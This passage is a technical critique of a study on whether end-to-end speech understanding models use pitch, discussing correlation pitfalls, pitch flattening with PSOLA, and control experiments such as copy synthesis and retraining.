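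The commands also came from only eleven people. Winter and Grice (2021), in *Independence and generalizability in linguistics*, illustrate the problem with 28 data points from four people. A regression that treats the points as independent gives a narrow interval for the slope, but once the model includes the individuals, the interval becomes much wider, because for conclusions about people the sample size is really four. The French study has about 237 commands per speaker. If m is the number of utterances per speaker, and ρ is the share of a measure's variance that lies between speakers, clustering multiplies the variance of a correlation near zero by roughly

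1 + (m − 1) · ρ_F0 · ρ_error.

Suppose that differences between speakers account for 70% of the variance in mean F0 and 5% of the variance in word error rate. Both figures are invented, as the study reports neither. The factor is then about 9, so the 2,612 commands are equivalent to about 280 independent ones, and the threshold for significance rises from 0.04 to 0.12. Correlations of 0.06 and 0.09 would both fall below it. The approximation is rough with so few speakers, but it gives an idea of how much the significance stars in the original table depend on assuming that the commands are independent.

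These correlations are also limited to *word* errors, in a network that outputs no concepts or intents. The study reports no correlation between pitch and concept errors, although concept error rates were available for each utterance. It does report a correlation of r = 0.26 between those rates and the end-to-end recogniser's word error rates. If pitch affected concepts only through misrecognised words, and all the relations were linear, the expected correlation between pitch and concept errors would be 0.06 × 0.26, or about 0.016, which is below even the lenient threshold of 0.038.

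The pipeline provides a check on this approach because it can't use intonation as a cue to intent. Its recogniser's errors still correlate with F0 slightly more than the end-to-end network's do, so a correlation of this kind evidently doesn't distinguish a system that could use prosody to infer intent from one that can't.

### One attention map

Desot and colleagues also examined the model's attention weights. The decoder writes the output one character at a time, and at each step the weights determine how much each moment of the encoded recording contributes. In a plot of the weights for "ulysse baissez le store de la chambre" ("ulysse lower the blind in the room"), attention was stronger around the symbols that mark the action and the device. The same recording's pitch contour in Praat rose on the words for those concepts. For comparison, they plotted the weights for "ah bah ça tombe bien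 alors" ("ah well that's good then"), which contains no concepts, and found no extra attention around the spaces between words.

The second plot makes it less likely that the extra attention was due to spaces, but it doesn't show whether the cause was pitch or the words themselves. "Baissez" and "le store" are higher in pitch, and they are also the words that the model has to mark, so we would expect even a model with no sensitivity to F0 to give those moments more weight. Attention weights only identify moments, and each moment of the recording contains vowels, consonants, loudness and pitch together.

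Attention weights are an unreliable guide even to which moments of an utterance matter to the model. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) compares attention weights with saliency maps, made by masking parts of the sound and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. The attention weights captured only about 50% of the input's relevance. One reason is that the decoder attends to the encoder's output, in which each position already contains information from its neighbours. When Papi and colleagues masked the encoder's output instead of the sound, attention still accounted for only 52–75% of the relevance at best. The French model has an older type of encoder than the ones they tested, but its recurrent layers run through the utterance in both directions, so it also mixes information across time.

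### Where the pitch peak falls

Desot and colleagues measured F0 every 10 milliseconds in 2,557 commands and used forced alignment, which matches a known transcript to the sound, to find when each word began and ended. They noted which word in each command had the highest F0. In 1,222 commands, or 47.79%, the peak fell on a word belonging to a concept. Devices accounted for 538 of these peaks, actions for 509 and rooms for 131. They suggest that people make more effort when they talk to a home system, which raises the pitch of important words.

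The 47.79% figure can't be interpreted without knowing how often the peak would fall on a concept word by chance, which the study doesn't report. Its example commands suggest that this rate would be high. In "hestia s'il vous plaît baisser la lampe de la chambre" ("hestia please lower the lamp in the bedroom"), six of the ten words lie inside concept labels, because articles and prepositions count as part of the concept. In "vocadom euh allume la bouilloire" ("vocadom uh turn on the kettle"), three of the five words do. In both commands, a peak on a random word would fall on a concept word 60% of the time. If those examples are typical, the peak fell on concept words less often than chance would predict.

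Many of the other peaks fell at the start of the command. Six keywords that appear in the study's example commands ("ulysse", "ichéfix", "minouche", "vocadom", "hestia" and "chanticou") account for 439 of them. "Cirrus", "téraphim" and "messire", which look like keywords too, add 303, and the openers "dis", "hé" and "allô" ("say", "hey" and "hello") add 250. Together these make up 39% of all the peaks. This is consistent with speakers calling the system first and then letting their pitch drift down. Words later in an utterance also had lower pitch in the Mandarin data of *A new kid on the block*.

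A fair chance level would account for both problems. For each command, one could calculate the share of voiced time (the stretches that have an F0) that falls in concept words, then average these shares. To allow for the downward drift, one could subtract the typical F0 at each position in a command before looking for the peak. Averaging F0 over a whole word would also be safer than using its maximum, because the maximum depends on a single 10-millisecond measurement, so one tracking error can move the peak to the wrong word.

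Desot and colleagues then checked how many of the concepts with the highest F0 each system recovered. The end-to-end model found 75.00% and the pipeline 74.22%, a gap of about ten commands out of 1,222. Because both systems processed the same commands, the significance of the gap depends on how often exactly one of them was right. If that happened on 190 commands, for instance, the end-to-end model would have been right on 100 of them and the pipeline on 90, a difference that chance could easily produce. A gap of ten would be significant only if exactly one system was right on no more than about 20 commands, which is hard to believe of two such different designs that each missed about 300.

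Even if the gap on high-pitch concepts were reliable, it would need to be compared with the gap on the remaining concepts. Over the whole test set, the end-to-end model had a concept error rate of 32.12% and the pipeline 36.24%, a difference of about four points. On the concepts with the highest pitch, the end-to-end model's recovery rate was less than one point better. This comparison is only rough, because the error rate also counts invented concepts. But if high pitch helped the end-to-end model find concepts, its lead should be larger on those concepts than elsewhere, and there is no evidence here that it was. Desot and colleagues read the result as a hint that their model is slightly *less* affected by pitch than the pipeline, which would be robustness to pitch rather than reliance on it. They call the model's ability to benefit from prosody "less clear" in their introduction, but state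 in their conclusion that the model exploits prosody.

### Accents and slots in English

Stehwien and Vu's work on ATIS, the collection of English travel queries, inspired the peak count, and their data do allow a comparison with chance. In 607 utterances, their automatic detector put a pitch accent on about 90% of the words with a slot label and, their counts imply, on about a third of the words without one. Accents therefore do correlate with slots in these queries.

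The exact size of the overlap depends on the detector, which Stehwien and Vu trained on 80 minutes of radio news. In 50 of the utterances, a person marked accents on 74% of the slot words, while the detector marked them on 82%.

The overlap could also come mostly from the vocabulary, in which case a model could label the slots without detecting any accents. Among the words without a slot label, the detector marked "which" and "please" as accented 94% of the time, "list" 87%, "from" and "to" 17% and "the" 16%. Stehwien, Vu and Schweitzer (2018) note in *Effects of Word Embeddings on Neural Network-based Pitch Accent Detection* that accents "tend to correlate with certain words", and they found that word identity could improve detection within a corpus. A model that treated every accented word as a concept would mislabel the many accented words outside the slots, although Stehwien and Vu note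 that most of these words are still meaningful and point to the speaker's intention.

In follow-up work, Stehwien and Vu (2017) gave accent features to two neural networks that label slots in recognised text, with small positive effects. Stehwien and Vu suggested that accents may help mainly where the recogniser has output a wrong or unknown word, and that ATIS may leave little room for improvement because its range of topics is narrow. Comparing a system with and without accents gives better evidence of their usefulness than counting overlaps. But these networks received accents as an explicit input, whereas an end-to-end model has to find them in the audio.

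### Two invented models

A model that ignores pitch can still make errors that correlate substantially with it, as an example with invented numbers shows. One woman records 100 commands in a quiet room and 100 with a vacuum cleaner running, raising her voice over the noise. Her mean F0 is 190 Hz on half of the quiet commands and 210 Hz on the other half; on the noisy commands, it is 210 Hz on half and 230 Hz on the other half. The model discards pitch, but noise makes it miss words. Its word error rate is 0% on half of the quiet commands and 20% on the rest, and 20% on half of the noisy commands and 40% on the rest. Errors are unrelated to pitch within each condition, but the two correlate across all 200 commands because the noise raises both.

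Over all 200 commands, F0 has a variance of 200, word error rate has a variance of 200, and their covariance is 100. So

r = 100 / √(200 × 200) = 0.5.

That is almost three times the largest end-to-end correlation with pitch in the French study, even though the model has no access to pitch.

Conversely, a model can rely entirely on pitch even when its errors don't correlate with mean F0. Suppose speakers record "La fenêtre est ouverte" 100 times as a question and 100 times as a report. In each set, half of the recordings have a mean F0 of 180 Hz and half 220 Hz. A second model treats every final rise in pitch as a question and every final fall as a report. Speakers end 10% of their questions with a fall and 10% of their reports with a rise, equally often at each mean F0. The model gets these 20 recordings wrong, ten at 180 Hz and ten at 220 Hz. The correlation between mean F0 and intent errors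 is zero, although reversing the final pitch movement would change the model's answer on every recording.

This is partly because mean F0 doesn't capture the direction of a pitch contour. But correlating *errors* with pitch is also a poor way to test whether a model relies on intonation, because a model that used intonation perfectly would make no errors to correlate. Correlating the model's answers with pitch would be more informative. In this example, whether the model answers "question" correlates perfectly with whether the pitch rises at the end.

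### What statistical adjustment can repair

**Within-speaker centring** subtracts each speaker's own averages before computing r. If xᵢⱼ is the mean F0 of speaker i's utterance j, r is the correlation between xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ and yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ. This removes everything constant for a speaker, such as sex, age and habitual pitch. *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) describes a version that estimates one slope common to all individuals and tests it without treating repeated observations as if each came from a different person. Centring would not help in the vacuum cleaner example, because all 200 commands came from one woman and subtracting her average leaves the correlation at 0.5.

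**Partial correlation** adjusts for a third variable z that someone has measured:

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)].

Let z record whether the vacuum cleaner was on. It correlates at 0.71 with both pitch and errors, so the top of the fraction is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the false association disappears. But this works only when the labels are accurate. If someone mislabels one recording in ten in each room, both correlations with z fall to 0.57 and the partial correlation is 0.26, which is highly significant with 200 commands. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that this problem is general. In their simulations and calculations, adjusting for an imperfectly measured variable led to false positives nearly 100% of the time in some cases, and large samples made the problem worse. The French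 study has noise labels for only 204 of its noisy utterances, so adjusting the full correlation this way would have required more labelling.

**Mixed-effects models** handle several influences together. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024) used one to compare error rates between demographic groups, with a separate baseline for each speaker. An adaptation for pitch and concepts could take the number of concept errors Eᵢⱼ in an utterance with Nᵢⱼ reference concepts to follow a Poisson distribution with mean λᵢⱼ, where

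log λᵢⱼ = log Nᵢⱼ + β₀ + β₁pᵢⱼ + β₂zᵢⱼ + rᵢ + sᵢpᵢⱼ.

Here pᵢⱼ is the utterance's pitch relative to the speaker's average and zᵢⱼ is the noise. The term rᵢ lets some speakers be harder to understand than others, and sᵢ lets pitch matter more for some speakers than for others. The main coefficient of interest is β₁, the average effect of pitch. A term for the wording would also be useful, since some commands are difficult in anyone's voice. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) included terms for both speakers and target words. Winter and Grice warn that such models correct for non-independent observations only if they include every important source of variation. With eleven speakers, any estimate of how much speakers differ will be rough.

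Such adjustments can change the result considerably. In *Which words are hard to recognize?*, which the French study cites, Goldwater, Jurafsky and Manning (2010) analysed the errors of two recognisers on telephone conversations between 144 speakers. They measured each word's pitch relative to the average for the speaker's sex, allowed for curved relations, and gave each speaker and each word its own baseline. When they considered pitch alone, errors increased with mean pitch and decreased with a wider pitch range. In the full model, mean pitch made little difference over the most common values, with errors rising only when it was extremely high, and a wider range no longer predicted fewer errors. Differences between speakers remained large in the full model, and when they fitted separate curves for two speakers, errors rose steeply with pitch for one and hardly at all for the other. In the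 more recent data on voice commands, *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* found no significant effect of mean pitch (p = 0.38) or pitch variation (p = 0.61) on recognition in a model with a baseline for each speaker.

Statistical adjustment cannot establish which variable causes which. Suppose pitch, loudness and errors all correlate, and the association between pitch and errors disappears after adjusting for loudness. Speaking up may raise a person's pitch and separately overload the microphone, in which case pitch has no effect on errors. Or raising the pitch may make the voice louder, and the loudness may cause the errors, in which case pitch affects errors through loudness. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that these two explanations can produce exactly the same correlations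 and call for the same statistical test. Telling them apart requires changing a recording's pitch without changing its loudness. Desot and colleagues took a step in that direction when they flattened the pitch of their test recordings.

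## Removing pitch variation from the test speech

The tester runs the same model on each recording twice, once as recorded and once with its pitch flattened to a constant F0, and compares the errors. Both versions come from the same recording, so a difference in errors can't come from some speakers having higher voices or some rooms being noisier. When Desot and colleagues flattened their smart-home recordings, the end-to-end model's concept error rate rose by almost eight percentage points, which is their best evidence that the model uses prosody.

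### Moving the pulses of the voice

During a vowel, the vocal folds open and close at a nearly regular rate. Each cycle sends a pulse of sound through the throat and mouth, whose shape turns it into an "a" or an "ou". Pitch depends on the spacing of the pulses, while the vowel depends mostly on the form of each pulse. Software can therefore change the pitch by moving the pulses closer together or further apart without changing their form. The usual technique is pitch-synchronous overlap-add (PSOLA). *Pitch-Synchronous Waveform Processing Techniques for Text-to-Speech Synthesis Using Diphones* (Charpentier and Moulines, 1989) described it as a way to modify prosody and join recorded fragments in speech synthesis.

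Flattening with PSOLA takes four steps:

1. The software estimates F0 throughout the recording.
2. It marks every cycle of the voice, for example at the cycle's largest peak.
3. It replaces the F0 contour with a constant, say 200 Hz, and places new marks at the matching interval, here 5 milliseconds.
4. For each new mark, it finds the nearest old mark and copies the sound around it to the new position. Each piece covers about two cycles and fades in and out at its edges. Where pieces overlap, the software adds them together.

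Aalto University's *Pitch-Synchoronous Overlap-Add (PSOLA)* describes the basic algorithm, and Praat's *overlap-add* (2007) explains how Praat handles sounds like "s" that have no F0. If two neighbouring marks are more than 20 milliseconds apart, Praat treats the gap as voiceless, places no new marks in it and copies the original sound.

Suppose the last vowel of "La fenêtre est ouverte", spoken as a question, lasts 100 milliseconds at 250 Hz, so it contains 25 cycles. At 200 Hz, only 20 cycles fit into the same time, so the software leaves out five. An earlier vowel of the same length at 180 Hz contains 18 cycles, so the software repeats two of them. Both vowels still last 100 milliseconds, but the pitch no longer rises between them.

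### What else changes

The words normally remain intelligible because each piece of sound keeps its distribution of energy across frequencies. Pauses and durations stay the same, but loudness changes a little. The last vowel of "ouverte" becomes roughly 1 decibel quieter because it has a fifth fewer pulses per second.

Flattening doesn't remove accents completely either. *Awareness of Rhythm Patterns in Speech and Music in Children* flattened the pitch of sentences to 223 Hz for a listening test about rhythm. The syllable with the main stress lost its pitch movement but was still louder and longer than its neighbours. A model that uses accents to find important words could still detect the accents from loudness and duration, and its error rate after flattening would then understate how much it relies on them.

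The method can also damage the recording. Charles University's *PSOLA modification of speech* warns that background noise and creaky voice may prevent Praat from estimating F0 correctly. If the software fails to detect a voice, it copies that stretch unchanged, including its pitch. If it wrongly detects a voice in noise, it rearranges the noise at regular intervals, which can produce a buzz. Even when it tracks the voice perfectly, each piece includes any background noise from that moment, so the software repeats or drops noise along with the pulses. This is a particular concern for the French recordings, some of which contain the sound of a vacuum cleaner or a television.

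Speech with completely flat pitch also sounds strange. According to *Upward Shifts in the Internal Representation of Frequency Can Persist*, a study of cochlear implant users, listeners commonly hear it as a robotic talker. A speech model's training data may contain nothing like it.

Flattening the pitch may make words harder to recognise, even in a language without tones, because it removes a small cue to the identity of some consonants. *The Tonogenesis Continuum in Tibetan* points out that whether the consonant at the start of a syllable is voiced can influence the pitch that follows.

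A tester can catch the worst failures by measuring F0 again after resynthesis. F0 should hardly vary, and the same parts of the speech should be voiced as before. Desot and colleagues don't report such a check.

### Which constant?

Desot and colleagues resynthesised all of each speaker's utterances at that speaker's average F0. The Tibetan study and *Effects of Semantic Context and Fundamental Frequency Contours on Mandarin Speech Recognition* flatten each utterance to its own mean, which keeps the differences in average pitch between a speaker's utterances that Desot's method removes.

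Flattening each utterance to its own mean pitch changes the pitch as little as possible, but it can preserve some information about the original contour. A question with a final rise might average 215 Hz and the matching statement 195 Hz. The question would still be higher after flattening, and a model could learn, or could already have learned, that higher utterances tend to be questions.

Using the speaker's mean removes that difference but changes some recordings more. If a woman whose pitch averages 200 Hz raises her voice to 240 Hz over a vacuum cleaner, flattening her command to 200 Hz removes its melody and also lowers it by about three semitones. Any additional errors could come from either change. The method also needs an accurate average for each speaker. Desot and colleagues had found that unfiltered pitch values include high-pitched noise, and they don't state whether they filtered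 the values before averaging them for this experiment.

Using a single pitch for everyone would be worse for a mixed group of speakers. Raising a man's voice from 120 Hz to the 223 Hz used in the rhythm study would shift it by almost eleven semitones.

Instead of a constant, the tester can use the pitch contour of another utterance by the same speaker, stretched or compressed to fit. The speech then has natural-looking pitch movements rather than a robotic monotone, but they no longer match the words. This removes useful information but also adds misleading information. If the borrowed contour ends in a rise, the model may take a command for a question, which would show that it responds to the rise, not that it needed the original fall. A constant is easier to interpret when the test is only about the absence of pitch information.

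### The French results

Desot and colleagues trained a second end-to-end recogniser on MFCC features, which the pipeline's recogniser used, to see whether the filter-bank features made a difference.

| System | Score | Natural pitch | Flattened | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline recogniser, MFCC | word error rate | 22.92% | 21.48% | −1.44 |
| End-to-end recogniser, MFCC | word error rate | 47.60% | 49.90% | +2.30 |
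| End-to-end recogniser, filter bank | word error rate | 46.50% | 50.20% | +3.70 |
| End-to-end understanding model | concept error rate | 32.12% | 40.02% | +7.90 |
| – men | concept error rate | 32.90% | 41.94% | +9.04 |
| – women | concept error rate | 30.74% | 36.58% | +5.84 |
| – men, utterances above the speaker's average pitch | concept error rate | 42.40% | 53.32% | +10.92 |
| – women, utterances above the speaker's average pitch | concept error rate | 32.36% | 37.89% | +5.53 |

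The overall rise in concept errors is nearly twice the end-to-end model's original four-point lead over the pipeline. Desot and colleagues don't report the pipeline's concept error rate on flattened speech, but since its recogniser did slightly better, there is no obvious reason for that rate to have risen much.

The results on high-pitched utterances add less evidence than they seem to. Desot and colleagues call the losses on these utterances significant but don't report a statistical test. For men, flattening raised concept errors by 26% of their original level on high-pitched utterances and by 27% on all utterances. For women, the increases were 17% and 19%. Flattening did no more proportional damage to high-pitched utterances than to the rest, even though it also lowered their overall pitch. Before flattening, the model made more concept errors on high-pitched utterances, especially for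 men, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that high pitch helps it.

When presenting these results, Desot and colleagues conclude that the end-to-end model "is more robust to pitch variation". As with the pitch peaks, this is a claim about robustness, whereas in the paper's conclusion they say that the model uses prosody.

### The case for prosody

The best argument for their conclusion comes from the pipeline's recogniser. Its word error rate fell by 1.44 points when pitch variation was removed, or about 450 fewer errors in a test set of roughly 31,000 words. If resynthesis had garbled the speech, this recogniser should have done worse. So the words were still recognisable, and what the end-to-end model had lost was the pitch. That model's concept errors also rose by 25% relative to their original level, while its word errors rose by 8%. One would expect this difference if pitch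 helped the model mark concepts in addition to any help with words.

*Yeah, Un, Oh* (2024) describes a model that predicts from the audio of a conversation when a listener will say something like "yeah" or "oh". Flattening the pitch of its input in Praat did not significantly worsen its predictions, and neither did flattening the intensity. A network that works directly from audio can therefore still work on speech edited this way, at least for that task.

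### Two very different recognisers

But the pipeline's success shows only that its own recogniser could handle the flattened speech. The end-to-end network differs from that recogniser in several ways that could make it more sensitive to resynthesis.

The difference may partly come from the input. The pipeline's recogniser takes MFCCs, which blur F0 and some of the traces that resynthesis leaves in the fine detail of the spectrum. Flattening the pitch worsened the second end-to-end recogniser's score by 2.30 points with MFCCs and by 3.70 with richer features, so the richer features may account for some of the damage. They can't account for all of it, because that recogniser still got worse with MFCCs while the pipeline's improved.

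The end-to-end network may even have received pitch as an explicit input. Desot and colleagues built it with the default settings of ESPnet, a toolkit for end-to-end speech recognition. According to *ESPnet* (Watanabe, Hori and colleagues, 2018), most of the toolkit's ready-made recipes combine 80 filter-bank values with 3 pitch values at each time step. The French study mentions only filter-bank features. If the network also received pitch features, flattening the pitch gave it constant values where it had always received varying ones, and it could have failed because the input was so unusual.

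The pipeline's recogniser also adapts to each speaker by making a first pass through the speech and adjusting the features to suit the voice before transcribing. Desot and colleagues flattened all of a speaker's utterances to the same pitch, so each speaker's recordings may have shared many distortions, which the adjustment could have partly cancelled. The end-to-end network has no separate adaptation step.

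The training speech might also explain why flattening the pitch reduced performance more for men. The pipeline's recogniser was trained on 473 hours of real recordings. The end-to-end network started from the same recordings plus 81 hours of synthetic commands, all in one female voice, and its last stage of concept training used 3,800 synthetic sentences and only 1,651 real ones. *Corpus generation for voice command in smart home* (Desot, Portet and Vacher, 2020) compared the synthetic voice with the real test speakers on a measure of acoustic distance. The average distance was 5.72 for men and 5.32 for women, compared with 1.85 between real speakers saying the same sentences, so men's voices were somewhat less like the synthetic voice. A model that is already less reliable with male voices might lose more performance from any disturbance, whether or not it uses pitch.

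Background noise makes it even harder to conclude from one recogniser's results that flattening the pitch left the speech undamaged. In *Effect of F0 contour on perception of Mandarin Chinese speech against masking*, listeners in quiet understood nonsense sentences equally well with flattened or natural pitch, but in noise or over competing talkers they understood the flattened ones much less well. Mandarin is tonal, so flattening should make less difference to listeners in French. For English sentences in noise, *Musicians do not benefit from differences in fundamental frequency* reports a small but significant difference between natural and monotone speech. Pitch movement may help a listener follow a voice through noise, and a weak recogniser could need this help more than a strong one. Desot and colleagues had already labelled the noise in 204 utterances, so they could have compared the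 effect of flattening on these with its effect on quiet ones.

The experiment also lacks a copy-synthesis control, in which the recordings pass through the same software with their pitch unchanged. Ekstedt and Skantze (2022) show why some such control matters in *How Much Does Prosody Help Turn-taking?*. They tested networks that predict who will speak next in a telephone conversation. Besides flattening the pitch, they shifted whole pitch contours while keeping their movements. In theory the shift should not affect turn-taking, but the networks' performance still changed somewhat, most of all in the one with the finest time resolution. Some of the French network's eight-point loss could likewise come from altering the recordings rather than from removing pitch variation.

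### How many concepts went missing with their words?

Even if losing pitch caused all the damage, it may have done so by making words harder to recognise, which is claim (b). The end-to-end recogniser's 3.70-point rise in word errors is not unusual for a language without tones. In the Tibetan study, recognisers for two non-tonal varieties lost 3.8 and 5.8 points when the researchers flattened each test utterance to its mean pitch. The recogniser for Lhasa Tibetan, which is tonal, lost 10.7. The study compared only original and flattened speech, so the non-tonal losses could come from consonant cues, distortion or the unfamiliar monotone.

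How much of the rise in French concept errors could the additional word errors explain? One rough estimate uses the correlation of 0.26 between the two error rates across utterances. If the rates vary about equally from one utterance to the next, a 3.70-point rise in word errors predicts a rise of

0.26 × 3.70 ≈ 1 point

in concept errors. That would leave almost seven points unexplained.

But the correlation treats all word errors alike, and flattening may have affected particular words. Over 31,000 words, a rise of 3.70 points is about 1,150 new word errors. If the 2,612 commands contain two concepts each on average, a rise of 7.90 points is about 410 new concept errors. Misrecognised words could explain the whole rise in concept errors if just over a third of the new word errors each caused one. That share seems high, because many of the 31,000 words are in conversation that contains no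 concepts, but the published totals don't rule it out. The two rises also come from different networks, one trained only to transcribe and the other to mark concepts.

The understanding model's own output could settle much of this. One could count the concept marks that disappeared after flattening in commands for which the model wrote the same words both times. If many disappeared, (b) would not be enough.

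Missing marks alone would not establish claim (c), that the model uses pitch accents to find concepts, because distortion could also remove marks. But Desot and colleagues had identified the word with the highest F0 in each command. If the model relied on those peaks, flattening should have harmed concepts that contained the peak more than other concepts in the same commands. The study doesn't make this comparison. The larger proportional rise in concept errors is compatible with (c), but also with many other explanations.

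### No test of intent

The published result supports claim (a), that the output changes when the pitch changes, only if reactions to the editing itself count. It leaves claims (b) and (c) open. It does not support claim (d), that prosody decides between intents, because Desot and colleagues report no intent scores for flattened speech.

The network with the 32.12% concept error rate could not have produced any intent results, because it had finished its concept training but had not yet learned to mark intents. The intent F1 score of 74.57% comes from a later version with another round of training. Nevertheless, the paper concludes that prosody improves the prediction of "intents and in particular concepts".

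Flattening the pitch of the later version's input would have only partly filled the gap. The keywords, and phrases such as "est-ce que" in many of the questions, usually reveal the intent even in a monotone. Even if flattening did little harm on average, the model could still rely heavily on pitch in the few sentences that need it. Ekstedt and Skantze found something like this in their turn-taking networks. When the networks had to predict who would speak after a silence, flattening the pitch did less harm than flattening the intensity or filtering out the higher frequencies. But they also synthesised pairs of English utterances in which the longer one begins with the same words as the shorter one. In the example they plot, a network predicted a change of speaker towards the end of the short utterance but not at the same point in the long one. The words up to that point are identical, so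 the network must have used prosody.

For a home assistant, the corresponding test would take two recordings of the same words, such as "La fenêtre est ouverte" spoken as a question and as a statement, and flatten the pitch of both to the speaker's mean. Suppose a model gets both intents right in 32 of 40 pairs before flattening. If it relies on the final rise or fall in pitch, it should start giving the same intent for both recordings, and the number of correct pairs should drop towards zero while its transcripts stay the same. If it still gets about 32 pairs right, it must be using another difference between the recordings, perhaps the length of the last syllable.

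## Separating the loss of prosody from damage to the sound

A model may do worse on flattened speech because it needed the pitch, which would be a loss of prosody. It may also do worse because the software garbled some of the words, or because its training data contained nothing like a monotone. To check for these other two causes, a tester can pass recordings through the same software with their pitch unchanged, see whether recognisers and people still understand the flattened speech, and retrain the model on that speech. Desot and colleagues reported an eight-point rise in concept errors, but their only check was a version of the intelligibility test, done with a recogniser of a very different design.

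### Copy synthesis

Copy synthesis rebuilds a recording with its own pitch contour, so any new errors come from the rebuilding.

Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens*, studied how changes in pitch affect speech units, which are numbered categories of sound that a language model can read much as it reads text. To produce the units, a speech model converts each short stretch of a recording into a list of values, and a clustering program replaces the list with the number of the most similar category. They changed the pitch with WORLD, a program that separates speech into its F0, the outline of its spectrum and its noisiness, then recombines them. When they raised the pitch of one word by 15%, between 6% and 13% of that word's units changed in HuBERT, a widely used speech model, depending on the layer and the number of categories. The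 reference speech had also been rebuilt with WORLD, but without the pitch change, so rebuilding alone can't explain the changed units.

Rebuilding speech with a vocoder may itself damage the sound, and listeners can judge how much. In *ARIS* (2026), listeners rated copy-synthesised sentences from 0 to 100, with the natural recordings hidden among them for comparison. A tester who compares WORLD-flattened speech with the original recordings, instead of with rebuilt recordings whose pitch is unchanged, will mistake any effect of this damage for an effect of pitch.

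With PSOLA, the method that moves the pulses of the voice, copy synthesis may do too little damage to the sound to be a fair control for flattening. If the pitch doesn't change, the new pulse marks fall almost exactly on the old ones, and the overlapping pieces add up to nearly the original waveform. The software doesn't drop or repeat any cycles, whereas it does both when it flattens the same recording. *Controllable Neural Prosody Synthesis* (2020) describes the artefacts of pitch-shifting as proportional to the size of the shift, and copy synthesis involves no shift.

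A better control would move the pulses about as far as flattening does but keep the melody. Ekstedt and Skantze came close to this when they lowered each speaker's pitch contour to 90% of its original value, a shift of almost two semitones. For their tests on single utterances, they chose a network that made 50 predictions a second over one that made 100, partly because the shift had disturbed the 50-prediction network less.

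But a lower voice might itself affect a model. To avoid this, a tester could flatten a recording and then restore its original contour, which takes two rounds of dropping and repeating cycles. If the model does as well on the restored recording as on the original, damage from those edits can't explain its worse performance on flattened speech. A poor result would be harder to interpret, since two rounds do more damage than one. And a good result would not rule out that the monotone itself disturbs the model.

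### Are the words still there?

To check whether the words are still recognisable, the tester runs a speech recogniser on the original, copy-synthesised and flattened recordings and compares the word error rates. The recogniser should process sound in the same way as the model under test, ideally with the same encoder. If the model produces a transcript, that is even better evidence.

People can do the same job, as in *Musicians do not benefit from differences in fundamental frequency*, where 60 people reported the words of natural and monotone sentences in noise. The researchers scored every word except "the", "a" and "an", and accepted obvious misspellings. A French test could leave "le", "la" and "un" out of the scoring. Each listener should hear a given command in only one version, because hearing it once would make its words easier to recognize the second time.

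Flattened speech may be harder to understand even if the software left every vowel and consonant intact. *Effect of F0 contour on perception of Mandarin Chinese speech against masking* cites earlier studies in which flattening made sentences less intelligible. One explanation is that the rises and falls of the voice direct listeners' attention to the content words, so listeners may miss words in a monotone because the prosody is gone. If people understand the restored recordings as well as the originals but the flattened ones less well, the missing pitch variation is a likelier cause than damage from the software.

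A recogniser can also fail on words that are still present in the sound if it has not been trained on such speech. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, low-pass filtered English speech at 300 Hz, which removes all sound above that frequency, and a recogniser's character error rate rose from 9.01% to 91.11%. Chi and colleagues trained a recogniser on speech filtered at the same frequency, and its word error rate on filtered test speech was 57.5%, which means it got at least 42.5% of the words right. The two tests used different speech and different measures, but they indicate that a recogniser's failure on unfamiliar sound is poor evidence that the words are gone.

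### Retraining on flattened speech

The same problem arises with images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) evaluates methods that rank the parts of an image by their importance to a network. If the network does worse when the top-ranked parts are deleted, those parts may have been informative, or the network may be reacting to gaps it didn't encounter in training. The paper proposes deleting the top-ranked parts from the training images as well and training a new network on them. Because the new network has been trained on images with gaps, any remaining drop in performance is more likely to come from the missing information.

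Ekstedt and Skantze suggested a similar experiment for speech, because their networks had never been trained on a perfectly flat voice. Chi and colleagues ran one for spoken question answering, in which a model is given a spoken question and a spoken passage and must find the part of the passage that contains the answer.

Their passages come from recordings of Wikipedia articles. The training set has 46,186 questions and 244 hours of passages, and the test set has 2,382 questions. A "verified" subset contains 408 test questions that people picked by hand because the passage gives enough information to answer them. Chi and colleagues prepared three versions of all this speech:

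- **Natural:** the original recordings.
- **Flattened:** pitch and intensity held at each utterance's average, with timing unchanged. They call this the lexical condition.
- **Filtered:** only the sound below 300 Hz. They call this the prosodic condition.

Their flattening is therefore more drastic than the French one. It can introduce more artefacts, because holding the intensity constant makes breaths very loud.

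WavLM, a speech model pre-trained on unlabelled recordings, converts the sound into units from a set of 1,000, and consecutive repeats of a unit are merged. Longformer, a language model for long documents, then reads the units of the question and the passage and predicts where the answer starts and ends. Chi and colleagues trained only Longformer and left WavLM unchanged. They repeated each training run with three random seeds, which set the random choices made during training, and averaged the results.

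The main score is a frame-level F1, which measures how well the predicted and correct stretches of time overlap. Suppose the answer lasts from second 2 to second 4 and the model marks second 3 to second 5. Half of the marked time is correct and the model has found half of the answer, so precision, recall and F1 are all 50%. To estimate chance performance, Chi and colleagues replaced the passages with white noise of the same length. Their models scored at most 6.03 on the noise.

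These are the scores on the full test set, with the standard deviation over the three seeds:

| Trained on | Tested on natural | Tested on flattened | Tested on filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 33.27 ± 1.20 | 26.12 ± 0.59 | 10.04 ± 0.47 |
| Flattened | 26.72 ± 0.41 | 32.37 ± 0.12 | 8.94 ± 0.61 |
| Filtered | 8.33 ± 0.51 | 6.96 ± 1.25 | 18.49 ± 0.67 |

When the naturally trained model hears flattened speech, it loses

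33.27 − 26.12 = 7.15 points.

Without the retrained model, one might take this as the contribution of pitch and loudness. But a model trained and tested on flattened speech scores 32.37, so the loss that remains after retraining is only

33.27 − 32.37 = 0.90 points,

or 13% of the original drop. (The original table doesn't state which axis is training. If it is the other one, the drop is 6.55 points and the remainder is still 0.90.)

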